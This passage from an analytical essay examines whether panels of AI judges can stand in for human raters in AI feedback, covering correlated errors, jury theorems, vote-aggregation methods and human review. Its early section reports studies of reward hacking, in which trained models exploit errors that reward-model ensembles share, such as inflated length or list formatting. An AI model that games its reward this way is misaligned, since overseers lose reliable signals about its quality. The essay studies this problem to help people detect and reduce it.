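Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google ran the best-known test of whether combining scores prevents this. Their paper, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), studied reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. They pretrained five small language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per size.

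The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 outputs, they put different outputs first more than half the time. Errors that ordinary tests miss can therefore affect what a developer selects.

Eisenstein and colleagues next combined reward models into ensembles of five. The models in some ensembles came from five different pretraining runs, while those in others shared one run and differed only in fine-tuning. The table gives results for choosing the best of several summaries. A larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original model.

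| Method of scoring | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five reward models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Ensembles helped more when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed in fine-tuning, which supports the view that near-copies add less than separately trained judges. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data, so it may have missed some shared errors. Evaluation with a separate model, PaLM 2, also showed that ensembles helped, but it showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

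The ensembles also failed in ways that their members shared. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such changes in the trained models' outputs:

- A model trained to be a helpful assistant began to give about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the replies in the preference data had this format, whether raters had preferred them or not.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length.
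- The same summaries copied much longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained to be factually accurate became shorter.
- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training amplified both preferences. The lists are harder to explain, since raters had shown no preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves outputs far from the examples the reward models have seen, and that the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction there.

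The reward models in this experiment were small, shared a design and were trained on the same labels. Judges from different companies differ in more ways, so they might resist reward hacking better. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models.

Later experiments have not solved the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied training in several rounds, with new preference data and a new reward model in each. Different ways of combining the reward models performed similarly, although larger reward models benefited more from being combined. The most robust method was to pool all the preference data and restart training from the original model each round.

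*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested judges that had no correct answer to compare with. Three judges accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of a set of wrong programs. A rule requiring all three to approve would have passed 16.4% of the programs, compared with about 7% if the judges' errors had been independent. Two of the three judges were Qwen models, which may have raised the overlap. But in training, a Qwen model still learned to exploit the errors of a Llama judge, which came from a different model family.

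### Evidence that feedback from models still helps

Shared errors have not prevented AI feedback from improving models. Lee and colleagues found it about as effective as human feedback when people scored the results. If the judge and the trained model had shared a serious error that people could see, their scores should have been lower. The experiment can't rule out errors that people also miss, or problems that appear only with much more training.

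Model judges also improve as models do. Chen and colleagues found that the models that answered most accurately usually judged most accurately too, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming. A stronger judge may approve fewer wrong answers in total, even if it shares a larger proportion of its remaining errors with the model in training.

A student model can also learn from a supervisor without copying all of the supervisor's mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained each of four small models on a task, then used that model's labels to train three larger ones. They repeated this for 15 language tasks, which gave 180 training runs.

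| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger student before training | 75.1% |
| Smaller supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The students ended up more accurate than their supervisors. To see how, Goel and colleagues compared them with students trained on correct labels. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 71.9% of the time, so they had avoided repeating most of the supervisor's mistakes there. On questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 42.2% of the time, apparently because they had learned something new from the supervisor.

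Students gained more when their mistakes before training differed from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this correlation reflected the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after accounting for that difference. A dissimilar supervisor can help because its labels are more often right where the student is wrong.

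This result is compatible with the failures of reward-model ensembles because the students learned from a fixed set of labels, so training did not search for outputs that the supervisor would overrate. In reinforcement learning, the student's new outputs determine which of the judge's errors affect training. Goel and colleagues also warn that if stronger models keep making more similar mistakes, students will gain less from learning from one another.

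## Choosing, weighting and supplementing the judges

Developers can reduce the harm from correlated errors without building new models. They can choose judges whose mistakes overlap less, combine the votes with a better rule than simple majority, or add human raters where the models are weakest. Most of these methods require some items with known answers, and people usually have to supply those answers.

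### Choosing which models to include

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if judges erred independently, the best panel of a given size would contain the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly less accurate judge that makes different mistakes may be more useful. Their selection method therefore uses mutual information, the number of bits by which the votes reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. If yes and no are equally likely, a perfect judge provides one bit.

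The developer first collects every candidate's votes on labelled items and picks the most informative model. The developer then keeps adding whichever model provides the most new information, given the votes of those already chosen. If errors don't depend on which answer is correct, the information gained from judge j is

$$I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S)$$

Here Y is the correct answer, X stands for votes, E for errors and S for the judges already chosen. The first term is the information the new vote provides on its own. The second subtracts its overlap with the existing votes. Good judges' votes overlap partly because the judges are both right, so the third term adds back the information their errors provide about each other. The table applies the formula to adding a second judge to a first, when each is right 72% of the time.

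| Second judge | On its own | Overlap in votes | Overlap in errors | Bits gained (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 0.145 | −1 | +0.855 | 0 |
| Error correlation of 0.335 | 0.145 | −0.161 | +0.077 | 0.060 |
| Independent errors | 0.145 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.117 |

On the medical questions described earlier, a panel of five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. The panel chosen by accuracy had four OpenAI models, while the first panel had two, plus one each from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Google. The hidden correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families, so mixing families could lower the panel's error rate.

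Favouring variety too strongly gave worse results. A rule that used only the first two terms chose two of the weakest models, with accuracies of 66% and 67%, as the jury's second and third members. The jury's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the method also did better than choosing models by accuracy. With six models, its error rate was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for choosing by accuracy. These gains are small given how much labelled data they required. Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of the questions to estimate the information terms and to learn which answer was most likely for each pattern of votes. As on the medical questions, that second step worked poorly with large panels. With all 13 models, the error rate on MMLU rose to 17.1%, although GPT-4.1 alone had an error rate of only 15.0% in one of the runs.

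Li and colleagues tried a simpler method on their pool of 32 judges. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and considered every panel that replaced one or two of them. One version chose the panel with the highest spectral diversity among those more accurate than the starting panel, and another chose the most accurate panel. The table gives the results for panels of five, with diversity expressed as the number of human labels that would match it.

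| Task | Accuracy of the five best judges | Change when maximising diversity (accuracy; diversity) | Change when maximising accuracy (accuracy; diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 73.3% | +0.8 points; +28% | +1.0 points; +11% |
| SNLI | 86.9% | +0.3 points; +56% | +1.5 points; +41% |
| AlphaNLI | 93.8% | +0.2 points; +44% | +0.8 points; +24% |
| Toxicity | 68.5% | +0.3 points; +52% | +1.4 points; +33% |

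Across both panel sizes, choosing judges to maximise diversity raised diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The improvement therefore came from breaking up a group of strong judges that made the same mistakes. The new panels' votes were also closer to the split of human opinion.

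However, Li and colleagues scored each panel on the same 1,000 or so items they had used to choose it. A gain of 0.1 points is about one item, and with at least 3,645 panels to choose from, some would look better by luck. The increase in diversity is large enough to be convincing, but the gain in accuracy will probably shrink or disappear on new items.

Removing a judge can be as useful as replacing one. Kohli's panel of nine became more accurate on MNLI when any one of six judges was left out. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy the most, by 1.3 points, although the panel's effective number of votes fell slightly. Gemini was about as accurate as the average member, but its errors were closely correlated with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. This is another reason not to choose a panel by its effective number of votes alone.

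### Weighting the votes

A developer can also keep the same panel but give some judges' votes more weight. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for doing this when the correct answers are unknown. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict, and uses these answers to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the judges that seem more reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

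The method assumes that judges err independently once the correct answer is fixed, so it can count agreement as accuracy. Suppose again that five identical judges share a panel with four people. The copies always form the majority, so they appear to be right every time. The people, who are just as accurate, appear to be right only about 60% of the time, because that is how often they agree with the copies. The next round gives the copies even more weight.

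Kohli tested the Dawid–Skene method and two others that use correct answers. One weights each judge by its accuracy. The other uses the matrix of correlations between judges' errors to find weights that reduce the panel's shared error. Kohli estimated the weights for these two methods on four fifths of the items and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set.

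| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

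The first two methods closed at most 10.5% of the gap between the simple majority's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, a result Dawid–Skene achieved on AlphaNLI. Using error correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel 2.5 points less accurate on AlphaNLI. Kohli attributes this instability to overfitting, meaning that the weights partly reflect chance patterns in the items used to estimate them.

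Weighting by accuracy did almost nothing because the nine judges' accuracies on MNLI are so similar, ranging from 64% to 72%. With these accuracies as weights, even the five weakest judges together (about 3.3) outweigh the four strongest (about 2.8). Any five-to-four majority therefore still wins, and the weights matter only when votes are tied, which happened on only 11 of the 1,000 items.

A different approach, CARE (confounder-aware aggregation) by Jitian Zhao and colleagues, treats the judges' scores as a mixture of an output's true quality and other influences that several judges share, and tries to separate the two. Kohli reports that CARE reduced aggregation error by up to 25%. If it cut the panel's error rate on MNLI by the full 25%, accuracy would rise from 72% to 79%, closing about a third of the gap. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as the other methods, because correlations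 between companies' models are nearly as high as those within a family, but did not test this.

CARE has more difficulty with an influence that affects every judge the same way quality does. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't distinguish such an influence from quality without further assumptions.

### When a judge fails outright

Some errors are easier to remove because they affect one judge at a time. For example, a model may return text that the software can't read, and the software may then record a score of zero. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found that such failures affected an average of 0.6% of scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed on a third of the items.

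The mean is very sensitive to failures like these. If two judges give a reply 7 and 8 and a third score comes out as 0, the mean is 5, while the median is 7. Judges often score several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and honesty, so Acharya and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' scores. The calculation starts from the mean and repeatedly gives less weight to scores far from the current estimate. It can reduce the influence of an unusual combination of scores, even when each score looks plausible by itself.

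Acharya and colleagues tested the method by replacing some scores with wrong ones. When they moved the scores for individual qualities at random to the top or bottom of the scale, the geometric median had about 19% less error than the mean. With 30% of scores corrupted in this way, a panel of three small judges did better than a single judge with 18 times as many parameters. When the judges made only small, unbiased errors, the mean was the better choice.

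With three judges, this protection works only if at most one fails on an item. If all three overrate a reply by three points, the median is also three points too high. The experiments corrupted individual scores, so they provide little evidence about errors that judges share.

Acharya and colleagues do extend their theoretical guarantee to correlated judges, but it is too weak to be useful for these panels. The guarantee holds with probability at least

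$$1-\frac{1}{\beta^2 N_{\text{eff}}}$$

where β must be less than one half and N_eff is calculated like the effective number of votes. The result is above zero only if N_eff is greater than four. The relevant correlation in their panels was 0.45 to 0.53, which gives three judges an N_eff of about 1.5 and limits even an unlimited panel to about 2.2.

### What the pattern of votes can reveal

A weighted vote can use only how strongly each judge supports each answer, but the pattern of agreement among judges may contain more information. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that votes considered together can almost determine the answer even when each vote is useless on its own.

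Suppose that nine judges answer yes-or-no questions and both answers are equally common. When the correct answer is yes, all nine cast the same vote, which is as likely to be no as yes. When the correct answer is no, each judge flips a coin. Every judge is then right half the time, and so is the majority. But nine coin flips all match only about once in 256 tries, so a unanimous vote nearly always means that the correct answer is yes. A user who answers yes when the vote is unanimous and no otherwise will be right 99.8% of the time.

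The same thing can happen when every judge beats chance. Suppose that when the answer is yes, all nine judges vote yes together 70% of the time and no together the other 30%. When the answer is no, each judge independently votes no with probability 0.7. The majority is right about 80% of the time. A unanimous no is strong evidence for yes, since it occurs 30% of the time when the answer is yes and only 4% of the time when it is no. The rule from the first example is right 98% of the time here.

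To find such patterns in real votes, the study uses Ising models, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring magnetic particles align. For each possible answer y, the probability of a set of votes J is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\right)$$

Each vote J is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The number h describes how readily a judge votes yes, and W describes how strongly two judges tend to vote yes together. If W is the same whichever answer is correct, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the correlations. If W differs between the two answers, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges voted yes together.

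The method needs votes on many items but doesn't need the correct answers. It alternates between estimating the answers and estimating h and W, much as the Dawid–Skene method does. The researchers tested it with six judges on three tasks.

| Accuracy | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Accuracy of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
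| Ising model, same W for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different W for each answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

#### Why this doesn't contradict Kohli's result

A low effective number of votes doesn't limit what someone can learn from the whole pattern of votes, although Kohli writes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from about 2.2 effective votes. The effective number measures how much an average of the votes varies. In both examples above, the average error correlation is 0.5, which gives nine judges only 1.8 effective votes, but a suitable rule still finds the right answer almost every time.

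The methods Kohli tested use little of that pattern. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weights rely on each judge's error rates. The third method uses correlations between pairs of judges, but only to set fixed weights, so it could never count a unanimous no as evidence for yes. Kohli's results therefore show that these methods do little for this panel, but they don't rule out that another method could work.

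The theorem doesn't guarantee a gain on a real panel either, because it assumes the user already knows how the judges behave for each correct answer. In practice the user has to learn this from data, and the amount to learn grows quickly with the number of judges. The Ising model with a different W for each answer has 42 values of h and W to estimate for six judges, 90 for nine and 1,056 for 32. This model's results in the table came from 1,000 to 3,000 items per task.

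The pattern must also differ depending on which of the two answers is correct. It doesn't differ in Turkmen and colleagues' model of language-model errors, and in that model no rule does better than majority vote when the judges are equally accurate and equally correlated. Because the method is fitted without correct answers, it could also separate the items by something else that affects the votes, such as difficulty. The researchers suggest checking the fitted model on a small labelled set.

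The gains of 8 to 10 points over a simple majority are still the best evidence that a better rule for combining votes can help. The two studies shared three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Llama 4 models) but used different tasks. Running the Ising method on Kohli's votes would show whether the difference in results comes from the method or the tasks.

### Letting judges abstain

A judge that is likely to be wrong could also abstain. Karge proves a jury theorem for the system mentioned earlier, in which a judge votes only if its confidence, based on its record, is high enough. Abstaining can help considerably when a panel contains poor judges. Suppose five judges are each right 72% of the time and four are each right 45% of the time, all independently. The majority of all nine is right 74% of the time. If the four weaker judges abstain, the majority of the remaining five is right 86% of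 the time.

But a judge's overall record doesn't show which items will mislead it. In case A, every judge is right 72% of the time overall but only 20% of the time on the misleading items. If the decision to vote is based only on average accuracy, all the judges will vote on those items, and the majority will usually be wrong.

To avoid this, each judge would have to decide item by item whether to vote. Suppose each judge in case A votes on 90% of the ordinary items and 40% of the misleading ones, and the developer accepts a verdict only if at least six of the nine vote. The panel then gives a verdict on 81% of items and is right on about 97% of those, compared with 80% when every judge votes on everything. Most of this gain comes from requiring at least six votes. If the developer accepted any majority of those who voted, the panel would still get most of the misleading items wrong.

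The example assumes that the judges can detect which items they are likely to get wrong. Limited evidence suggests that some models can. In Bahuguna's tests, one small model's probabilities helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones across different science questions. But a judge that has learned a false claim may be as confident about it as about a true one.

### Too little disagreement

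Independent judges should disagree fairly often, so a developer can check a panel's independence by measuring how often its judges disagree. The binomial model that Sasahara and colleagues apply to AI advisers predicts how often a panel of independent judges will be unanimous on yes-or-no items.

| Accuracy of each judge | Three judges unanimous | Nine judges unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 1% |
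| 72% | 40% | 5% |
| 90% | 73% | 39% |
| 95% | 86% | 63% |

If nine judges with 72% accuracy all agree on a third of the items, their errors are almost certainly correlated. The same rate of agreement would be unremarkable for judges with 90% accuracy.

A developer can even estimate the error correlation without knowing which verdicts were wrong. If two judges have the same accuracy p on yes-or-no items and agree on a share A of them, then

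$$\rho = \frac{A - p^2 - (1-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

Two judges that are each 72% accurate and agree on 75% of items have an error correlation of 0.38. The developer needs a good estimate of accuracy to calculate this, because if the judges were right 80% of the time, the same agreement would imply a correlation of only 0.22.

Too little dissent is a warning, but it doesn't show that the unanimous verdicts are wrong. Nine of the judges described earlier, which are always right on 40% of items and right 55% of the time on the rest, would be unanimous on about 40% of items. That is far more than the 6% expected from independent judges with the same average accuracy, yet nearly all of those unanimous verdicts would be right. Someone has to check a sample of unanimous verdicts against correct answers to tell such a panel from one with many misleading items.

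### Adding people to the panel

People can help most where their mistakes differ from the models'. Zöller and colleagues tested this in 2025 by combining more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than groups of either alone. The researchers attributed this to doctors and models making different kinds of errors.

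How much people help also depends on the weight of their votes. Suppose two people join the nine models in case A, and each person is right 72% of the time on every item, independently of everyone else. If all 11 have one vote, the majority is right about 81% of the time, only slightly better than the models alone at 80%. On misleading items, most of the models are wrong and two extra votes can't outweigh them. If the models' majority verdict instead counts as one vote alongside the two people's votes, the majority of the three votes is right 84% of the time. Three such people without any models would be right 81% of the time.

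These figures are based on the assumptions that the people judge for themselves and are no more accurate than an average model. The doctors, however, were experts in the subject.

A developer can send people only the items on which the models seem unreliable. Kohli's results on MNLI, where the panel was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items, give an idea of what this would achieve.

| Items sent to people | Number of items | Panel errors among them | Errors expected in a random sample of that size |
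|---|---|---|---|
| All except unanimous and eight-to-one votes | 503 | 213 | 141 |
| All except unanimous votes | 681 | 251 | 191 |

People would therefore find many more errors by reviewing the divided votes than by reviewing a random selection. But they would have to review half to two thirds of the items, and they would still miss the 29 errors with unanimous votes, which are also the errors a user is least likely to suspect. Reviewing a small random sample of unanimous verdicts would at least show how common such errors are.

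Another option is Trust or Escalate, a method by Jaehun Jung and colleagues that Kohli describes. It uses a single model's confidence to decide when an item needs human review, and it provides guarantees about agreement with people. When judges share a mistake, these guarantees help only if people don't make it too.

### How many human labels a judge can save

To measure a model's accuracy, a developer can have a model judge grade a very large number of answers and have people grade a small random sample of them. Comparing the two sets of grades on the sample shows how far off the judge is on average, and the developer corrects the overall result by that amount.

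Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved a limit on correction methods in 2025. As Kohli summarises it, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

A simple case shows where a limit of one half can come from. Suppose the judge passes or fails each answer, and its verdicts have a correlation of c with the correct ones. With an unlimited supply of verdicts from the judge, the best correction of this kind reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision to a share 1 − c² of the original. If the judge and the model are both right with probability a, where a is above one half, this share can't be lower than

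$$\frac{1}{2a}$$

which is always more than one half. The judge reaches this minimum only if it fails every wrong answer and all its mistakes consist of failing right ones. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the saving is much smaller.

| Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the judge | Human labels needed in place of 100, best case | Human labels needed if both kinds of mistake are equally common |
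|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 56 | 80 |
| 99% | 99% | 51 | 76 |
| 90% | 95% | 37 | 48 |
| 60% | 95% | 19 | 20 |

A judge helps so little in evaluating an equally accurate model because the model's wrong answers are rare and the judge's own mistakes are just as common. The limit doesn't apply when the judge is clearly better than the model. A strong judge can replace about four fifths of the human labels when a developer evaluates a much weaker model, as in the last row. For the newest models there may be no better judge, and a panel of existing judges won't help much if, like Kohli's, it is hardly more accurate than its best member.

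## Whether the democratic argument survives the replacement

A developer who uses model judges still needs people to check them, but far fewer than before. Four arguments could support this replacement. A panel of models may be reliable because it has many members. A single model may be accurate enough to need no panel. A model may already contain the judgment of the many people who wrote its training text. Finally, models from different companies may vary enough to make up for their lack of independence.

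### A panel as a jury

The argument from numbers applies Condorcet's reasoning unchanged to models: each judge beats chance, so the majority of a large panel is almost always right. It fails because model judges' errors are correlated. A defender can make the weaker claim that the majority is more reliable than a judge picked at random from the panel. The panels that Kohli and Li and colleagues tested support this claim, but nothing guarantees it. In case C, where mildly misleading items were common, nine judges did worse than one. A developer has to compare a real panel's verdicts with known answers to find out whether the panel resembles case C.

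That requirement removes much of the theorem's appeal, which was that it gave a reason to trust a majority on questions nobody can check. If a developer needs checked answers to know whether voting helps, the reason to trust the panel is its record, and a single judge with a better record deserves more trust.

The size of the panel also matters much less than the theorem suggests. Panels of five of Kohli's judges average 1.96 effective votes, and the full panel of nine has only 2.18. Extra judges can even add votes for a shared bias. On the MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of their verdicts were "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only 16.5% of all the items.

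The theorem's conclusion can hold without independence, although Kohli, citing David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, describes independence as necessary. Large groups of judges with correlated errors can still approach certainty, but only if almost no items are misleading. The results for 32 judges suggest that misleading items are more common than that. The argument from numbers therefore supports using a few judges on tasks where a developer has checked that voting helps, but not treating a large panel as nearly infallible.

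### One accurate judge

If a judge's record matters most, a developer could use the most accurate model and do without a panel. This argument appeals to expertise rather than democracy. When the question is how an AI system ought to behave, Steingrüber and Baum call such approaches epistocratic because they leave the decision to experts or philosophical theories. In a democratic approach, the people the system affects decide.

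The jury theorem can also support a jury of experts, since it doesn't specify who should vote. But it offers less support for a jury of models, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. A jury of only the best models may therefore gain less from voting than a more varied one.

Critics of rule by experts object that experts' biases may harm certain groups, whose members would be unlikely to vote against themselves. Steingrüber and Baum find this plausible but think critics must also estimate the risk and show that democratic procedures avoid it, even though voters sometimes seem to choose against their own interests. A developer can test a model for some of these biases by changing a detail in a prompt, such as a person's nationality, and checking whether the verdict changes, but this detects only the biases someone thought to look for.

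A more basic difficulty is certifying that the judge is accurate. Suppose a developer tests two judges on yes-or-no items, using human labels that are right 90% of the time. The first judge is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the labellers' errors, so it will agree with the labels on only 86% of items (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The second judge is right 90% of the time and makes exactly the same mistakes as the labellers, so it will agree with every label. The developer would therefore choose the second judge, even though it is less accurate.

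This problem is smaller where a developer can check the answer without relying on human opinion, for example by running a program or verifying a formal proof. But a judge's accuracy on those tasks is weak evidence that it can tell whether a joke is cruel. Many questions about how a model should behave have no agreed answer key, and a developer who asks people to write one must first decide which people to ask.

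Steingrüber and Baum mention a possible way around this, a rule for acting under moral uncertainty that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. The rule gives each moral theory a weight w, scores an action by how choiceworthy it is on each theory, c, and recommends the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i c_i$$

Suppose a developer gives a weight of 0.7 to a theory that scores helping with a request at 10, and 0.3 to a theory that scores it at −40. Both theories score refusing at zero. Helping has a weighted total of −5, so a rule that picks the option with the higher total selects refusing, even though the theory with more weight favours helping. A model judge could apply this rule consistently, but someone still has to choose the weights and scores, and testing the judge's accuracy can't show whether those choices were right.

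### The crowd in the training text

The argument from inheritance is that a model doesn't need to join a crowd because it has already learned from one. Coyne similarly argues that when a model in Constitutional AI decides whether a principle applies to a reply, it draws on its vast pretraining data to provide evidence of what the principle's words mean. That evidence may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or a mixture of the two.

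Pretraining does resemble counting votes in one respect. Suppose a share s of the passages that answer a certain question say yes, and the model gives yes a probability of q. On these passages, training tries to minimise

$$-s\ln q-(1-s)\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest when q equals s. A model that learned the passages perfectly and then gave its most probable answer would report the majority view among them. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make the same point about populations in *Position*, arguing that this kind of training encourages a model to learn how a group speaks, so more text from the group should make the model represent it better.

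But unlike an election, the formula counts passages instead of people. Suppose 60 people know the right answer and write one passage each, while 40 people believe the wrong answer and write two each. The right answer would win a vote by 60 to 40, but the training text contains 80 passages for the wrong answer and 60 for the right one, so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 57%. People who write nothing have no influence, and a claim that many websites copy from one source counts many times. The jury theorem would not apply well even to a fair count of these passages, because their writers read and repeat one another.

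Later training can also move a model away from the population it learned from. Sorensen and colleagues argue that standard methods fit models to an average preference and treat disagreement as noise. Their early experiments and other studies suggest that this training may make a model's spread of answers less like a human population's. They also cite findings that many models lean towards the views of people who are male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. These studies date from 2023 or earlier, so they may not describe current models.

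A defender could reply that a model does something better than count passages in its training text. It may learn that textbooks are more reliable than anonymous comments and give a textbook's answer when a prompt asks for accuracy. It also has to judge items that no passage discusses, where counting is impossible. The reply may be right, but it makes the argument depend on the model's competence, which a developer would have to certify.

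If several models learn from much the same text, that text works like the shared evidence in Dietrich and List's model of a jury. Adding more models can correct mistakes in reading the text, but not mistakes in the text itself. How far this describes real panels depends on how much the models' training texts overlap, which is not publicly known.

The results on sentence pairs and short stories give little sign that a single model represents the views of many people. One model judge matched the split of human opinion little better than one human label did. The annotators aren't the people who wrote the training text, so a model could still reflect those writers' views. But the results count against using one model in place of a large group of annotators.

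### Variety in place of independence

Some epistemic democrats rely on a different mathematical result, which doesn't require independent votes. Lu Hong and Scott Page presented it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their framework, a group searches for the best solution to a problem. Each member improves the current solution until they get stuck, and another member continues from there.

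The table shows a small example adapted from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*.

| Current solution | Value | Solver A moves to | Solver B moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a |
| b | 0.50 | b | c |
| c | 0.75 | d | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d |

Solver A reaches an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, and solver B reaches 0.69. If they work together from a, A moves to b and gets stuck, B moves from b to c, and A moves from c to d, the best solution. Any number of copies of A would stay stuck at b, so a weaker solver can help A more than another copy of A would.

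Hong and Page's theorem shows that, under certain conditions and for some group sizes, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers will do better than a group of the best individuals from a larger random pool. It assumes that all solvers value solutions in the same way, that no two solutions have the same value, and that solvers never replace a solution with a worse one. It also assumes that no solver finds the best solution from every starting point, but that at least one solver can improve on any solution short of the best. Finally, it assumes that one solver is best on average and that there are unlimited copies of each.

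Landemore (2013) uses Hong and Page's results to argue that differences in how people see the world often matter more to a group than its members' individual competence. Because an assembly's size is limited, she concludes that its members should be chosen at random. A defender of model panels could argue by analogy that a mixture of ordinary models is better than several copies of the best one.

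#### What the theorem proves

Ten years after Hong and Page's paper, the mathematician Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that their theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die, and each throw adds a copy of the matching solver to a group. A random group made with 50 throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, so it can always find the best solution. In a larger pool made with 10,000 throws, the best 50 solvers will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. Together they do no better than one copy, which by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers, including the best one, with the best one alone.

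Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten random solvers did better than the ten best from a pool of 6,840. Thompson reproduced the result but doubted that diversity explained it. Groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when.

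Romaniega adds that the result depends on how the theorem treats copies. Two copies of a capable person could divide the work or continue where the other stopped, but the theorem assumes that they achieve no more than one would. This assumption is much more natural for model judges that always give their most probable answer. The theorem's critics therefore do not refute its lesson for models, that a developer gains nothing by adding copies of a judge that is stuck.

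#### Whether a panel of models fits

Most model panels vote, but Hong and Page's theorem is about deliberation. Grim, Bramson and colleagues explain in *Representation in Models of Epistemic Democracy* that this theorem supports arguments about deliberation, which it represents as a shared search, while Condorcet's theorem supports arguments about votes.

The theorem can't apply to the usual task in AI feedback, choosing the better of two replies. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, published in 2015, shows that no group can satisfy the theorem's assumptions when there are only two options. A solver never moves to a worse option, so one that starts at the better reply stays there. The theorem assumes that each solver fails from some starting point, so every solver must get stuck at the worse reply. But it also assumes that at least one solver moves away from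 the worse reply, which contradicts this.

The framework fits better when models take turns improving a written answer. Wherever the others get stuck, at least one model must still be able to make progress, and using models from different companies may not ensure this. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that diverse groups do well because their members are less likely to get stuck in the same place, while experts often use similar strategies. The strongest models resemble those experts in that they tend to make similar mistakes. All nine of Kohli's judges got the same 51 MNLI items wrong, so none could have corrected the others on those items.

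At least one judge was right on the other 949 items, although the majority was right on only 720. Nine judges guessing at random among three labels would include a correct guess on 97% of items, so a defender can't treat this difference as strong evidence of unused diversity. A correct answer on the panel is useful only if the group can recognise it, and the theorem assumes it can, because all solvers share the same accurate measure of value.

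Romaniega argues that a group needs someone who can improve on the other members where they fall short. This gives a developer a reason to look for a judge with a particular skill the others lack, which might be a model trained for that purpose or a person. A different company's general-purpose model may not have that skill.

### When there may be no correct answer

The arguments from numbers, competence and diversity all assume that some answers are better than others by a standard independent of the raters. Steingrüber and Baum note that this assumption is awkward for democrats who want to consult the public because they are unsure whether moral questions have a single right answer.

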